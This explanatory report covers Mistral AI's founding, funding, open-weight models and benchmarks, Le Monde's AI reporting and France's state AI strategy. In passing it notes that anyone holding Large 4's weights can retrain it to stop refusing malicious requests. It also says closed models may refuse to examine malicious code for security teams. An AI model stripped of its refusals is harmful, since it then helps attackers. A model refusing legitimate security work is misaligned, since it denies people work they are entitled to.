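# Morgane Tual, Mistral AI and France's national AI ambitions

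## Morgane Tual's articles and Le Monde's coverage of French AI

Morgane Tual is a journalist at the French daily *Le Monde*. Mistral AI is a Paris company that makes large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT. The trade press, including Glover's *Mistral AI*, presents it as Europe's rival to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023, after working in the AI laboratories of Meta and Google DeepMind.

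The search found no articles by Tual on Mistral or any other part of French AI, and no page confirming Tual's post, beat or dates at Le Monde. It did not reach the newspaper's author pages and archive, so Tual may still have written on the subject. It also did not settle whether Xavier Niel, a Le Monde shareholder, invested in Mistral as reported, what contracts the newspaper may have with AI companies, or what rules protect its newsroom from its owners. Several of Tual's colleagues have written about AI in France, chiefly Alexandre Piquard on its finances and David Larousserie on the science, but their articles are not evidence of Tual's opinions.

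The French state had an AI policy before the country had Mistral. Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), the official digest of a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, was published in March 2018. It expressed doubt that France and Europe needed a "European Google" to find a place in AI, and called for a model of their own. By the end of 2023 France had in Mistral a company at least comparable to the American ones, and President Emmanuel Macron was complaining about the European Union's AI Act. According to L'Express (2024), he thought it "not a good idea" to regulate much more than other countries do. The magazine counted the law among Mistral's main challenges.

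### Language models, parameters and open weights

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the opening "Paris is the capital of", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A chatbot's software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, building the answer one token at a time.

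The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are usually billions of numbers that act as the settings of one very long calculation. They start out random. In training, the developer's software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of 20% gives a penalty of about 1.61, while 50% gives about 0.69. After trillions of tokens, the parameters hold whatever the model has learned about grammar, facts and programming. Developers then usually turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers.

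The number of parameters largely determines who can run a model. At two bytes each, seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good desktop graphics card. A hundred billion take up 200 gigabytes and need several specialised data-centre chips. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, because the machines have to process all the training text and repeatedly adjust the parameters.

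An open-weight model has parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run under a stated licence. A bank or ministry can run such a model on its own machines, so its data can stay there and the supplier cannot switch the model off. This is much of the case for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or customer can run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. But the download may not include the training data or training code. Without those, users can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it or find out exactly what went into it.

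That is why "open source", Glover's term for Mistral's models, describes them only loosely. Open-source software comes with the code its programmers wrote, whereas a file of weights is closer to the finished program. The systems-analysis.ru reference entry *Mistral AI* prefers "open-weight" for this reason and because the company releases its models on different terms. Many come under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, others carry research or non-production licences, and some are available only as a paid service. Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* describes the company's mission as making the most advanced AI "open to all", and the same page offers custom systems to banks, manufacturers, armed forces and governments. A company can do both without contradiction, but the slogan alone does not show how much the licences vary.

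### Le Monde's reporters and the Paris summit

Le Monde published several articles on AI in the week before the AI Action Summit, a meeting of heads of state, companies and researchers in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The one that deals with Mistral, *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés* (Piquard, 2025), reports on Macron's televised announcement of €109 billion of investment in French AI and appeared the same day, 9 February.

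Piquard reports that Macron called the sum "the equivalent for France" of Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had announced in the United States a few weeks earlier. Piquard puts the American figure at $500 billion, or €485 billion. The French total is less than a quarter of that, so Macron's comparison depends on the words "for France". Piquard also explains that the money would mostly buy data centres full of chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

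Piquard gives Mistral one short paragraph. The company planned its own data centre in Essonne, south of Paris, at a cost of "several billion euros", and expected to inaugurate it "in the coming months". Its stated motive was independence. Piquard leaves the price, the timing and the motive in quotation marks, and introduces the motive with the verb *clamer* (to proclaim), which is a little cooler than "to say". Still, the motive makes sense, because a company can publish its models' weights and remain dependent on whoever owns the machines on which it trains the next model.

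Piquard sets out a disagreement about electricity. Macron argued that nuclear power gives France the most carbon-free energy in Europe, that its data centres are therefore "clean", and that because France exports electricity, it can supply them without taking any from households. Piquard responds that data centres are concentrated in a few places, and that people in the Paris region and Marseille already dispute whether the local grid can support them. Marseille had considered a moratorium on new ones. Organisations such as The Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, warn that data centres will compete for electricity with electric cars, trams and new industry. Macron can be right about the surplus even if Marseille's concerns are justified, because a country may well have spare power over a whole year and still lack the lines to bring it to a particular suburb.

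Piquard ends by arguing that investment on this scale risks blurring another message of the summit, about "sustainable" or "frugal" AI, and looks more like a race for power with the United States and China. The article relies on the president and the investors for the amounts, and quotes nobody else on how much of the €109 billion was new or how firmly anyone had committed to it. This limit is common in reports written within hours of an announcement. The article is therefore good evidence of what the investors promised in February 2025, but no evidence of what they later spent.

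Four days earlier, the newspaper's science supplement had run a cover story on AI by Larousserie, Six and Picard (2025) (the printed "Picard" is very probably a misspelling of "Piquard"). They ask how long the performance of AI systems will keep rising, and whether more of the same will lead to a superior intelligence or whether that will take a new invention. They treat the test scores with some caution, opening with "if the tests are to be believed" and putting "intelligence" in quotation marks. They start from 2020, when the best language model correctly answered 48.9% of the questions on the Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, a broad multiple-choice test with four options per question, on which blind guessing would score 25%.

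The rivals on the supplement's cover page are American and Chinese. Larousserie and colleagues mention OpenAI's spending plans, then DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose model they describe as cheaper and just as capable, apart from gaps in its knowledge left by Chinese censorship. The page presents France as the host of the summit and includes AI's environmental impact among the open questions. Larousserie had already covered that subject. *Climate, Press* (2023), from the Paris-Saclay computer science laboratory LISN, lists a Le Monde interview from May 2023, less than a month after Mistral's founding, in which Larousserie questioned Anne-Laure Ligozat about AI and global warming.

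Other reporters looked at the people using AI. In *L'IA générative dans les entreprises*, Anne Rodier and Jules Thomas (2025) found that French employees were well ahead of their employers in adopting it. They cite an October 2024 survey by the staffing company Adecco, in which 48% of the employees questioned used generative AI daily, up from 31% a year earlier. Of those who used it, 55% did so without permission or any agreed rules. Marie Degrand-Guillaud, who runs the online bank Nickel and coordinated a think-tank report on the subject, told them that companies were being very careful because major questions, including training, were still unresolved. Claire Morel of Syndex, a consultancy that advises works councils, said instead that managers did not want to raise fears about jobs.

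Rodier and Thomas's article presents mixed evidence on jobs without resolving it. A government commission had estimated that 5% of jobs in a country like France were directly replaceable. The consultancy McKinsey thought that automation could reach more than 30% of working hours in Europe and the United States by 2030. Both figures can be true, since a job may lose a third of its hours without disappearing. The article gives one clear French case of actual redundancies. Onclusive, a media-monitoring company, announced in September 2023 that it would cut nearly 200 jobs and cited AI. It postponed the plan after an outcry and carried it out in 2024, this time citing "competitiveness". Counts of such cases that rely on company statements will therefore miss some of them.

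Rodier and Thomas do not mention Mistral among the assistants used in French offices. They name ChatGPT, including in-house versions at the insurer AXA and the utility Veolia, and Microsoft's Copilot. Mistral is also absent from the interviews that open Violaine Morin's *Intelligence artificielle : comment ChatGPT métamorphose la triche scolaire* (2025), on cheating in schools. A pupil in Paris, aged about fourteen, guesses that perhaps five classmates do not use ChatGPT. A sixteen-year-old in Cergy has it write German homework at a modest level so as not to attract attention. A philosophy teacher calls its essays "formidable". A few interviews cannot measure a market, and Glover credits Mistral's own assistant, Le Chat, with a million downloads in its first two weeks. But the pupils and employees named American products, which suggests that Mistral trailed them among ordinary French users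 in the same week that Macron was presenting France as a power in AI.

### Xavier Niel's interests

On 9 February, Macron cited French investors including Iliad, a telecommunications group that had just promised €3 billion for AI, of which €2.5 billion would go to its data centres. Piquard adds in brackets that Xavier Niel, Iliad's founder, is a shareholder in Le Monde in a personal capacity. The note is brief and well placed, since readers learn of the connection in the same sentence as the investment.

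The connection is substantial even if Niel has never invested in Mistral. A group that spends billions on data centres gains when governments and companies decide that they need more computing power in France, whichever developer's models run on it. A stake in Mistral would add a narrower interest in that company's success over its competitors. Piquard's paragraph on Mistral, which directly follows the one on Iliad, has no note about Niel. If the reports of an investment are right, readers would have needed one there.

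A contract between Le Monde and an AI company would raise a different problem, because the company would pay the newspaper itself, and reporters covering the company would be writing about their employer's business partner. Disclosure helps readers in either case, but it does little for a reporter whose editor is under pressure. To protect that reporter, a newsroom needs rules on who appoints the editor and what shareholders may ask for.

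Piquard's article shows no sign of such pressure. It raises objections about crowded grids and a possible moratorium in Marseille, which are awkward for anyone building data centres in France, including Iliad. But one article is a small sample, and a shareholder's influence, if any, can also keep stories from being assigned.

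## How Mistral AI raises money and releases open-weight models

Mistral's founders spent several years making language models cheaper before they started the company. Arthur Mensch joined Google DeepMind in Paris in 2020 and worked on research that, according to Forbes' *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* (2026), showed that such models could cost far less to build than people had thought. Most models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. A smaller model trained on more text could do as well and was cheaper to run. Guillaume Lample, whom Mensch knew from the École Polytechnique, and Timothée Lacroix used these ideas at Meta to help build Llama, a set of small open-weight models released in February 2023. All three resigned soon after.

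Mistral AI's founders had no product when they went to investors. The timeline on the company's website dates its first employee to 5 June 2023 and its first funding round to 13 June. The founders offered their record and a promise to build good models for a fraction of what ChatGPT cost. They also believed that Europe needed its own models and that its governments and big manufacturers would pay for them. On that basis, Lightspeed, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a round of €105 million, at the time Europe's largest at such an early stage.

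### Five rounds and a small deal with Microsoft

A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company when they buy part of it. Mistral's valuation has risen at every funding round. The first three valuations below come from press reports at the time.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (seed) | €105 million | Lightspeed, US | about €240 million |
| December 2023 (Series A) | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz, US | about €1.9 billion |
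| June 2024 (Series B) | €600 million, including debt | General Catalyst, US | about €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 (Series C) | €1.7 billion | ASML, Netherlands | €11.7 billion |
| September 2026 (Series D) | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics, South Korea | over €21 billion |

The table covers only funding rounds, so it omits Microsoft's February 2024 investment. Microsoft put in €15 million, which would convert into shares at the next round, and began selling Mistral's models through its Azure cloud service. At Mistral's June 2024 valuation, that sum would buy about 0.25% of the company. The deal mattered more for giving Mistral access to Azure's customers than for the money.

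Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* gives the company's valuation in the latest round as "more than" €21 billion "post-money", meaning that it includes the €3 billion the investors had just paid in. The investors therefore received slightly less than 3/21 of the company, or about 14%. If €21 billion had been the valuation before the new money, the company would have been worth €24 billion afterwards and the same €3 billion would have bought 12.5%.

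The distinction also changes how fast the company seems to be growing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, writes that the valuation nearly doubled in a year, but the €21 billion includes the €3 billion just raised. Without that cash, the existing shares were worth about €18 billion, still a strong 54% increase on the earlier €11.7 billion (assuming that Mistral issued no other shares in between).

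Most of the outside money in Mistral is very probably foreign, since American firms led its first three funding rounds, a Dutch firm led the fourth and a Korean firm led the fifth. Only five of the 23 investors Mistral names in the Series D are French: BNP Paribas, the state investment bank Bpifrance, Carmignac, Eurazeo and Korelya Capital. Mistral does not give the investors' holdings, so outsiders can only work out an upper limit on the foreign share. Forbes put each founder's stake at 13% after the Series C. If the three founders neither bought nor sold shares in the Series D, each now has about 11%, and together they own a third of the company. Foreign investors would then own less than two thirds, because French funds and any employees with shares also hold part of that two thirds.

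ASML and Samsung led Mistral's last two funding rounds, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up, co-led the latest. Stanciuc sees significance in the backing from manufacturers "rather than from the American venture stack". But American investors are still involved, and Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed, General Catalyst, Nvidia and BlackRock all took part in the Series D.

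Rumours circulated in 2025 that Apple was planning an offer for the whole company, and Mensch confirms that Mistral has had "solicitations". According to Forbes, French or European competition authorities would be unlikely to approve a sale to a foreign buyer.

### From training run to download

Foreign shareholders matter less to a customer who already has the model's weights, because shareholders can't take them back. Mistral Large 4, the company's largest model so far, is a good example of an open-weight release.

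Training comes first. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that it took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in Mistral's own European data centres. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, has 3,800 chips. Either way it comes to between five and six million chip-hours. (The nickname is internet slang for a very fat cat. It comes from a joke of June 2026, when people online invented an enormous French model called "Le Chaton Fat".)

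On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a public preview, which let people send requests to the model on the company's machines but not download it. Developers, security specialists and government authorities tested it for three weeks while Mistral continued reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. On 29 October Mistral put the improved weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

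A model's licence determines what people may do with its weights. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. In May 2024 the company introduced a "non-production" licence for people who want to experiment with a model but not build a business on it. Before Large 4 was released, Franzen reported that Mistral planned a custom licence for it. It makes sense for a company that plans to depend on Large 4 to read that licence before comparing test scores.

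To run an open-weight model, users have to download it and find a machine that can hold it. At two bytes per parameter, Mistral 7B takes up about 15 gigabytes. Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Mistral's technical documentation, so the full file takes up about 2,100 gigabytes.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Weights | Memory at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.3 billion | open, Apache 2.0 | 15 GB |
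| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion, about 13 billion active | open, Apache 2.0 | 93 GB |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | not public | closed | only Mistral and its partners run it |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion, 49 billion active | open, custom licence planned | 2,100 GB |

Mixtral and Large 4 are mixture-of-experts models, in which much of the network consists of parallel blocks called experts, and only a few of them process any one token. In Large 4, Maier explains, each token passes through 4 of 128 experts plus one that handles every token. Each token therefore uses 49 billion parameters, called active parameters, or 52 billion counting the layers that turn text into numbers and back, which is why the press reports both figures. The amount of calculation per token depends on the active parameters, less than 5% of the total, but all the parameters must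 be held in memory because the next token may need different experts.

Large 4 therefore needs much less computation to run than its size suggests, but no less memory to store. Mistral also offers a compressed version, which fits on four Nvidia B200 chips according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The four chips have roughly 770 gigabytes of memory in total, so the compressed weights must average less than six bits each instead of sixteen. Such compression usually reduces accuracy slightly. A bank could easily afford four B200s, but most people who downloaded Mistral 7B could not.

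A customer that runs the model on its own machines can adapt it, usually by training it a bit further on the customer's own documents or code. This often means adjusting a small set of extra parameters and leaving the originals unchanged. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate it measured among open models. But anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing, and Mistral has no way to recall the file.

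Mistral charges customers for running the model on its own computers, which many prefer to buying chips. By Maier's figures, the price is $0.70 per million tokens of input and $2.10 per million of output. Mistral also builds custom models, rents out computing power, and sends engineers to work in customers' offices, a method it took from the American data company Palantir. It earns nothing directly from downloads, but the free weights act partly as advertising for these services. Some models are not free to download. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large* lists the first Large, released about ten weeks after Mistral gave Mixtral away, as closed.

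### How good the models are

That closed model was also about as close to the front as Mistral has come. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one score, ranks it third of the 43 models the group was tracking at the time of release. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* ranks its successor fourth of 68, and Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* ranks the update four months later 11th of 93. Mistral's scores rose from 120 to 126 to 129, but other companies' models were improving faster. By April 2026, Forbes was reporting that Mistral's best model would lose on one popular benchmark to a nine-month-old version of Anthropic's Claude.

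Large 4 at least narrowed the gap with the Chinese open models. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that the preview scored 38 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. It was the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, but it trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and called the cost of running the model its biggest fault.

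Three weeks later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index that bases 60% of the score on questions or answers that model developers cannot see. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The best models with published weights, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32, below the 36 of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in the French trade publication ActuIA, reports a score of 25 for the Large 4 preview. It adds that a dozen models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Opus's score did not change.

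A lower score on a harder test does not mean that the model got worse, but the gap to Opus also grew from 20 points to 33. This is probably partly because the open models' training data contained answers to the old public questions, which inflated their earlier scores, and partly because the new index tests more of what these models are bad at. On its new scientific research tasks, for example, most open-weight models scored under 10%, against 63% for the leader.

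The 25-point figure is for the preview, and Mistral released a better version two days later. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes programming jobs by typing commands, rose from 28% to 41%, one point ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, and some independent evidence supports this. In blind comparisons by the data company Surge, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's 64% of the time, to DeepSeek's 56% of the time, and to Claude Opus 5.5's 22% of the time.

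Other parts of the claim have weak support. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, against 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The test has 132 tasks, so the lead amounts to about half a task. Artificial Analysis reports 28% on the same benchmark for an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its maximum effort setting, which would put it well ahead. In security, Mistral's summary lists Large 4 as the leading open model, but its own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index shows it third at 51%, behind DeepSeek at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo at 56%. Maier's "mid-pack" seems about right for the model as a whole, with coding as its strong point.

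The question reached French politics in December, when the far-right leader Marine Le Pen said in a debate on AI that Mistral was six to eight months behind the Americans. Rozier (2026) checked the claim in *Mistral AI face à OpenAI, Google et Anthropic* and judged it almost right, though missing an important detail. The nine-month figure in Forbes, which predates Large 4, is not far off either. Such a lag measures how long ago an American model first did as well as Mistral's present one, not how long Mistral would need to catch up. Catching up could take much longer, or never happen, if the leaders are moving faster.

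### Independence as a product

Mensch does not really dispute the rankings, but he argues that a bank or a ministry often needs a model it controls more than it needs the most capable one. Anjney Midha, who led Andreessen Horowitz's investment in 2023, put the question as "Is Mistral at the top of the independence leaderboard?" Stuart Riley, the chief information officer of HSBC, says the bank uses several companies' models and turns to Mistral for work with sensitive data, where it has to know which country the model and the data are in. A closed model may also refuse to examine malicious code because the request looks like an attack. A security team can do little about that, but it can adapt an open model.

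Mistral counts more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and ASML. Forbes also mentions the supermarket chain Tesco, the shipping group CMA CGM, and government work in France and abroad. Revenue was reportedly well short of $50 million in 2024 and reached $200 million in 2025. Mensch expected monthly revenue of about $80 million by December 2026, with about 40% coming from outside Europe. The company was not yet profitable in April.

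Mistral's revenue is small beside OpenAI's $13 billion or Anthropic's $4.5 billion for 2025, but its valuation has been closer to theirs as a multiple of revenue. At $14 billion, Mistral was worth 70 times its 2025 revenue. Based on figures in Forbes, OpenAI was worth about 65 times its revenue and Anthropic 84 times. The Series D roughly doubles Mistral's multiple, to around 125, which only makes sense if revenue comes close to Mensch's forecast.

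Mistral has little presence among American companies. A Menlo Ventures survey of 500 executives put its market share at 2%, compared with 40% for Anthropic, in which Menlo is a large investor. Its record with consumers is also modest. Forbes, citing the analytics firm Appfigures, says Le Chat took seven weeks to reach its first million downloads, while Glover says it took two.

Critics in Silicon Valley call Mistral a "system integrator", a firm that installs technology for clients and makes much of its money from consulting. Forbes says the strategy works, which is fair as far as revenue goes. But Mistral's engineers will install any open-weight model a customer likes. A customer paying for control can get much of it by running a Chinese model on its own servers, and several Chinese models score higher than Mistral's. Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, switched to Chinese models in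 October 2026. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of General Catalyst, an investor in Mistral, considers dependence on Chinese models too risky for serious Western companies. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but a customer could reasonably worry about hidden flaws in the weights, or about whether the next version will be open at all. Mensch says customers have more confidence in how Mistral's models run and what biases they may have.

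The independence Mistral sells is also expensive for Mistral to provide. Mensch plans to have 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2027, at an estimated cost of $5 billion, which is more than the entire Series D. To help pay for it, he has turned to Abu Dhabi and reportedly to lenders. Mistral trained Large 4 on chips from Nvidia, which owns shares in Mistral and has begun publishing its own open-weight models.

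## How the French state backs its AI companies

Mistral's planned data centres would cost $5 billion, about twice what the French state committed under its national AI strategy between 2018 and mid-2025. The state cannot build a company like Mistral out of its own budget, but it can help by training researchers, buying shares, signing contracts, finding sites with enough electricity and promoting French products. It has done some of these much better than others.

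### Three phases since 2018

The strategy began in March 2018, when Macron adopted parts of the Villani report. He announced four aims: research and higher education, open data, help for the industries AI would change most, and ethical rules. The first phase mainly funded research. According to the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by France's national auditors, the state committed €1,272 million, including €588 million for research and €366 million for defence and security. It had planned €128 million for university courses below doctoral level but committed none of it. The auditors call these figures approximate because officials had trouble reconstructing their accounts.

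The government announced the second phase in November 2021, and most of it began in 2023. Its main aim was to spread AI through the economy, but two thirds of the budget again went to research and higher education, and only €10 million, about 1%, went to helping companies adopt AI. After ChatGPT appeared, officials added €136 million for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, while cuts reduced the total budget by a third.

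| Phase | Main aim | State money planned | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | Research | €1,527 million | €1,272 million |
| 2023–2025 | Spreading AI through the economy | €1,500 million, cut to €1,055 million | €830 million by June 2025 |
| From February 2025 | Computing, talent, wider use, trustworthy AI | €335 million in the measures below, then €655 million in June 2026 | – |

The third phase began in the week of the Paris summit. The French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025) followed in July. It aims to have all large French companies, 80% of small and medium-sized ones and half of the very smallest using AI by 2030. The auditors list costs for five third-phase measures, which total €335 million, including €210 million that was already in earlier plans.

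*Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's dossier that launched the third phase, puts the government's investment in AI since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. This is the sum of the first two budgets. By June 2025 the state had committed about €2.1 billion, and it had paid out only €289 million of the second phase. A broader count, which includes AI projects elsewhere in the France 2030 investment plan, comes to €3.4 billion by the end of 2024.

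The same dossier cites France's rise from 13th to fifth place in the Global AI Index, an international ranking, between 2023 and 2024. The Cour des comptes dates the rise a year later, which must be a mistake, since the dossier came out in February 2025. The second phase can hardly have caused the rise, because its largest scheme, a network of nine university centres called IA Clusters, received its first commitments only in late 2024.

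### From "European Google" to national champion

Five years after Villani's report doubted that France needed a "European Google", officials were looking for something similar. At the start of 2023, only one French company was working on models like the one behind ChatGPT, and the auditors describe France as almost completely dependent on foreign technology in this field. The national AI coordinator, a civil servant at the economy ministry, met the main entrepreneurs, often before they had founded a company or chosen to build it in France. About a dozen French developers of generative AI soon emerged.

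By February 2025 Mistral had become a national champion, a company that a government promotes as its country's leading competitor in an industry. The dossier puts it first among France's AI companies, and François Bayrou, then prime minister, cited it in the foreword as proof that AI could do more with less. Villani's supporters could still claim some success, since Mistral publishes its weights and trains on a small budget, so it isn't a copy of Google. But by 2025 ministers were citing valuations, whereas the 2018 report had called for a distinctive way of developing AI.

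Macron was the most direct, telling viewers in a television interview just before the summit to download Le Chat instead of ChatGPT. Mistral had released the mobile app three days earlier, so it is hard to separate the effect of his advice on early downloads from that of the launch. Such an endorsement costs the state nothing, but it ties the president's reputation to a product he does not control.

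Direct grants to Mistral look small beside its private funding, which included €1.7 billion raised in September 2025. France 2030 supports one project in which Mistral, the companies Artefact and Giskard, the national library and the national audiovisual archive aim to train models on more French cultural material that is free of copyright. The state budgeted €58 million for all projects under its call for shared generative AI resources, such as open models and data, and had paid out €9 million by June 2025.

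Public computing power has helped researchers more than companies. The state spent €40 million to expand Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris, from 37 to 126 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Demand is still more than five times its capacity. A much larger public computer, Alice Recoque, was due by the end of 2026.

Bpifrance, the state investment bank, buys shares in companies alongside private investors. Unlike with a grant, the state can make money if the company does well and lose it if the valuation was too high. The bank is to invest €10 billion in AI by 2029, several times what the national strategy has spent so far. It already owns part of Mistral, though foreign investors led all of the company's funding rounds. The AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, attributes this pattern to the small size of European funds in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu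 n° 46* (2026), the record of a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. She says French start-ups can raise their first few million at home, but foreign funds take over once they need €100 million or more. In her view, this is also when investors influence where a company builds and expands.

### The case for spending more

The €10 billion originated in a proposal the government turned down. In March 2024 the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle called for about €5 billion a year of public investment over five years, nearly 18 times what the state later committed annually in the second phase. The government had appointed the commission, which was led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure. It argued that a country without its own AI industry would grow poorer and depend on others for a technology that affects everything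 else. Mensch brought expertise the commission needed, but his company stood to gain from its advice while he was a member.

The commission wanted a €10 billion fund for AI companies and tax changes to steer household savings towards innovation. The government rejected both proposals, but later promised €10 billion through Bpifrance.

An independent counter-report criticized the commission's treatment of risk. The commission's report has chapters on working conditions, the quality of information, damage to the planet, and whether to prepare for an AI "smarter than us". The disagreement is over how far such risks should change the spending. Funding French models and computers reduces the danger of dependence on American suppliers, but it also adds a competitor to the AI race. If the greater danger is that developers lose control of their systems, that funding is hard to defend without serious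 spending on safety.

French budgets so far favour the first view. In the second phase, the state set aside 3.4% of the budget for evaluating AI models and making them secure, mainly through a new national institute called Inesia. By June 2025 it had committed none of this €36 million. Bayrou called the institute a first in Europe, although Britain had opened one in 2023.

### Contracts

A government that buys from a company gives it revenue and a reference to show other customers, and can stop buying if the product is poor. For these reasons the Cour des comptes considers contracts more efficient than direct aid, but it found that the state had hardly used them. The government's digital agency preferred to build its own tools. One of these, a chatbot for staff at local public-service centres, gave poor answers and could not reliably trace its sources. More than 200 public products use another,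 which gives government software access to open models, though the auditors found little objective evidence of the tool's effect.

In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement that lets the forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models. It sets the terms under which they can order, so it doesn't show how much they will buy. The military also has its own classified supercomputer, Asgard, which cost €600 million, opened in September 2025 and has no connection to the internet. Open weights have practical value on that kind of machine because the model has to run without relying on its maker.

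Universities are also customers. In June 2025 their shared software agency partnered with a large French AI company, very probably Mistral, to develop a chatbot for students and staff.

### Who promised the €109 billion

The €109 billion Macron announced on 9 February 2025 is far larger than all of this, but hardly any of it was the state's money. The largest pledge came from the United Arab Emirates, which offered between €30 billion and €50 billion for a data-centre campus. Brookfield, a Canadian investment manager, promised €20 billion, including €15 billion for data centres. Fluidstack, a British computing company, promised €10 billion for one large site. These three foreign pledges make up between 55% and 73% of the total, depending on the Emirati figure. Counting Iliad's €2.5 billion for data centres, more than half of the total is for buildings, chips and power connections.

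Such pledges are only loosely binding. Investors can spread them over many years, count projects already under way, or wait until customers appear. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale after the summit, one speaker described the total as private investment and asked how officials would follow up on the commitments.

Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX formed a joint company in 2025 to build a data-centre campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. They intended to start construction in the second half of 2026 and open the first part in 2028. Mistral has moved faster by itself and has already trained Large 4 in its own data centres, though with a tiny fraction of the chips a gigawatt could power.

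Macron called the total France's equivalent of Stargate, and on size alone the comparison is fair. The French total is about 22% of the American sum, but France has a fifth of the American population and about a ninth of its economic output. That makes the French total roughly equal per person and twice as large relative to the economy.

The comparison is weaker in what each sum covers. Stargate is one programme serving one company, OpenAI, whereas Macron added up separate pledges from many investors. A comparable American figure would also include Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Antoine Valentin's written question to the government from July 2026, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, cites Stanford University's estimate that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. That estimate measures something different from data-centre pledges, but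 it suggests how far a French total spread over several years falls short of a single year in the United States.

### Land and electricity

The government's main contribution to the €109 billion is making data centres easier to build. It identified 35 sites covering 1,200 hectares, some able to take up to a gigawatt of power, with grid connections from 2027. It cut the target time for permits from nine months to six. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle also planned to remove data centres from the remit of the national commission that organises public debates, and to eliminate one level of court appeal, which it expected to save nine to 18 months. People in places like Marseille, where the effect on the grid is already disputed, would have fewer chances to object.

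Large data centres can also get a tax reduction of €10.50 per megawatt-hour if they meet environmental conditions, and those with steady consumption can get a further €5.70 per megawatt-hour off their network charges. If the Fouju campus reached full size, ran at full power all year and qualified for both, it would save nearly €200 million a year, compared with the roughly €280 million a year the state committed to the entire second phase of its AI strategy. In practice data centres run below full power, so the saving would be smaller, but cheap electricity could easily become France's largest subsidy to AI, and most of it would go to the owners of the machines.

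The same campus would use 12.3 terawatt-hours a year at full power, equal to 14% of France's net electricity exports in 2024. That supports Macron's argument that the country has power to spare. But the grid operator was already connecting 5 gigawatts of other data centres in February 2025, and those could use up to half of the surplus.

### The auditors' verdict

In its November 2025 review, the Cour des comptes found that France led Europe, including Britain, in generative AI, and that the number of French AI start-ups had doubled since 2021 to more than 1,000. It also praised officials for changing course quickly after ChatGPT's release.

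The auditors mostly criticised the state's work outside research and start-ups. After seven years, about a third of Villani's recommendations were still largely untouched. The promised spread of AI through the economy had not happened, schools and adult training were behind, and the civil service's record was "very disappointing". The state was also slow to pay out money, and by June 2025 it had paid 35% of what it had committed to the second phase, or 27% of the budget. The government had begun each new phase without properly evaluating the one before. The auditors made ten recommendations. The first was to replace the coordinator, whose staff was little more than one deputy, with a general secretariat answering to the prime minister.

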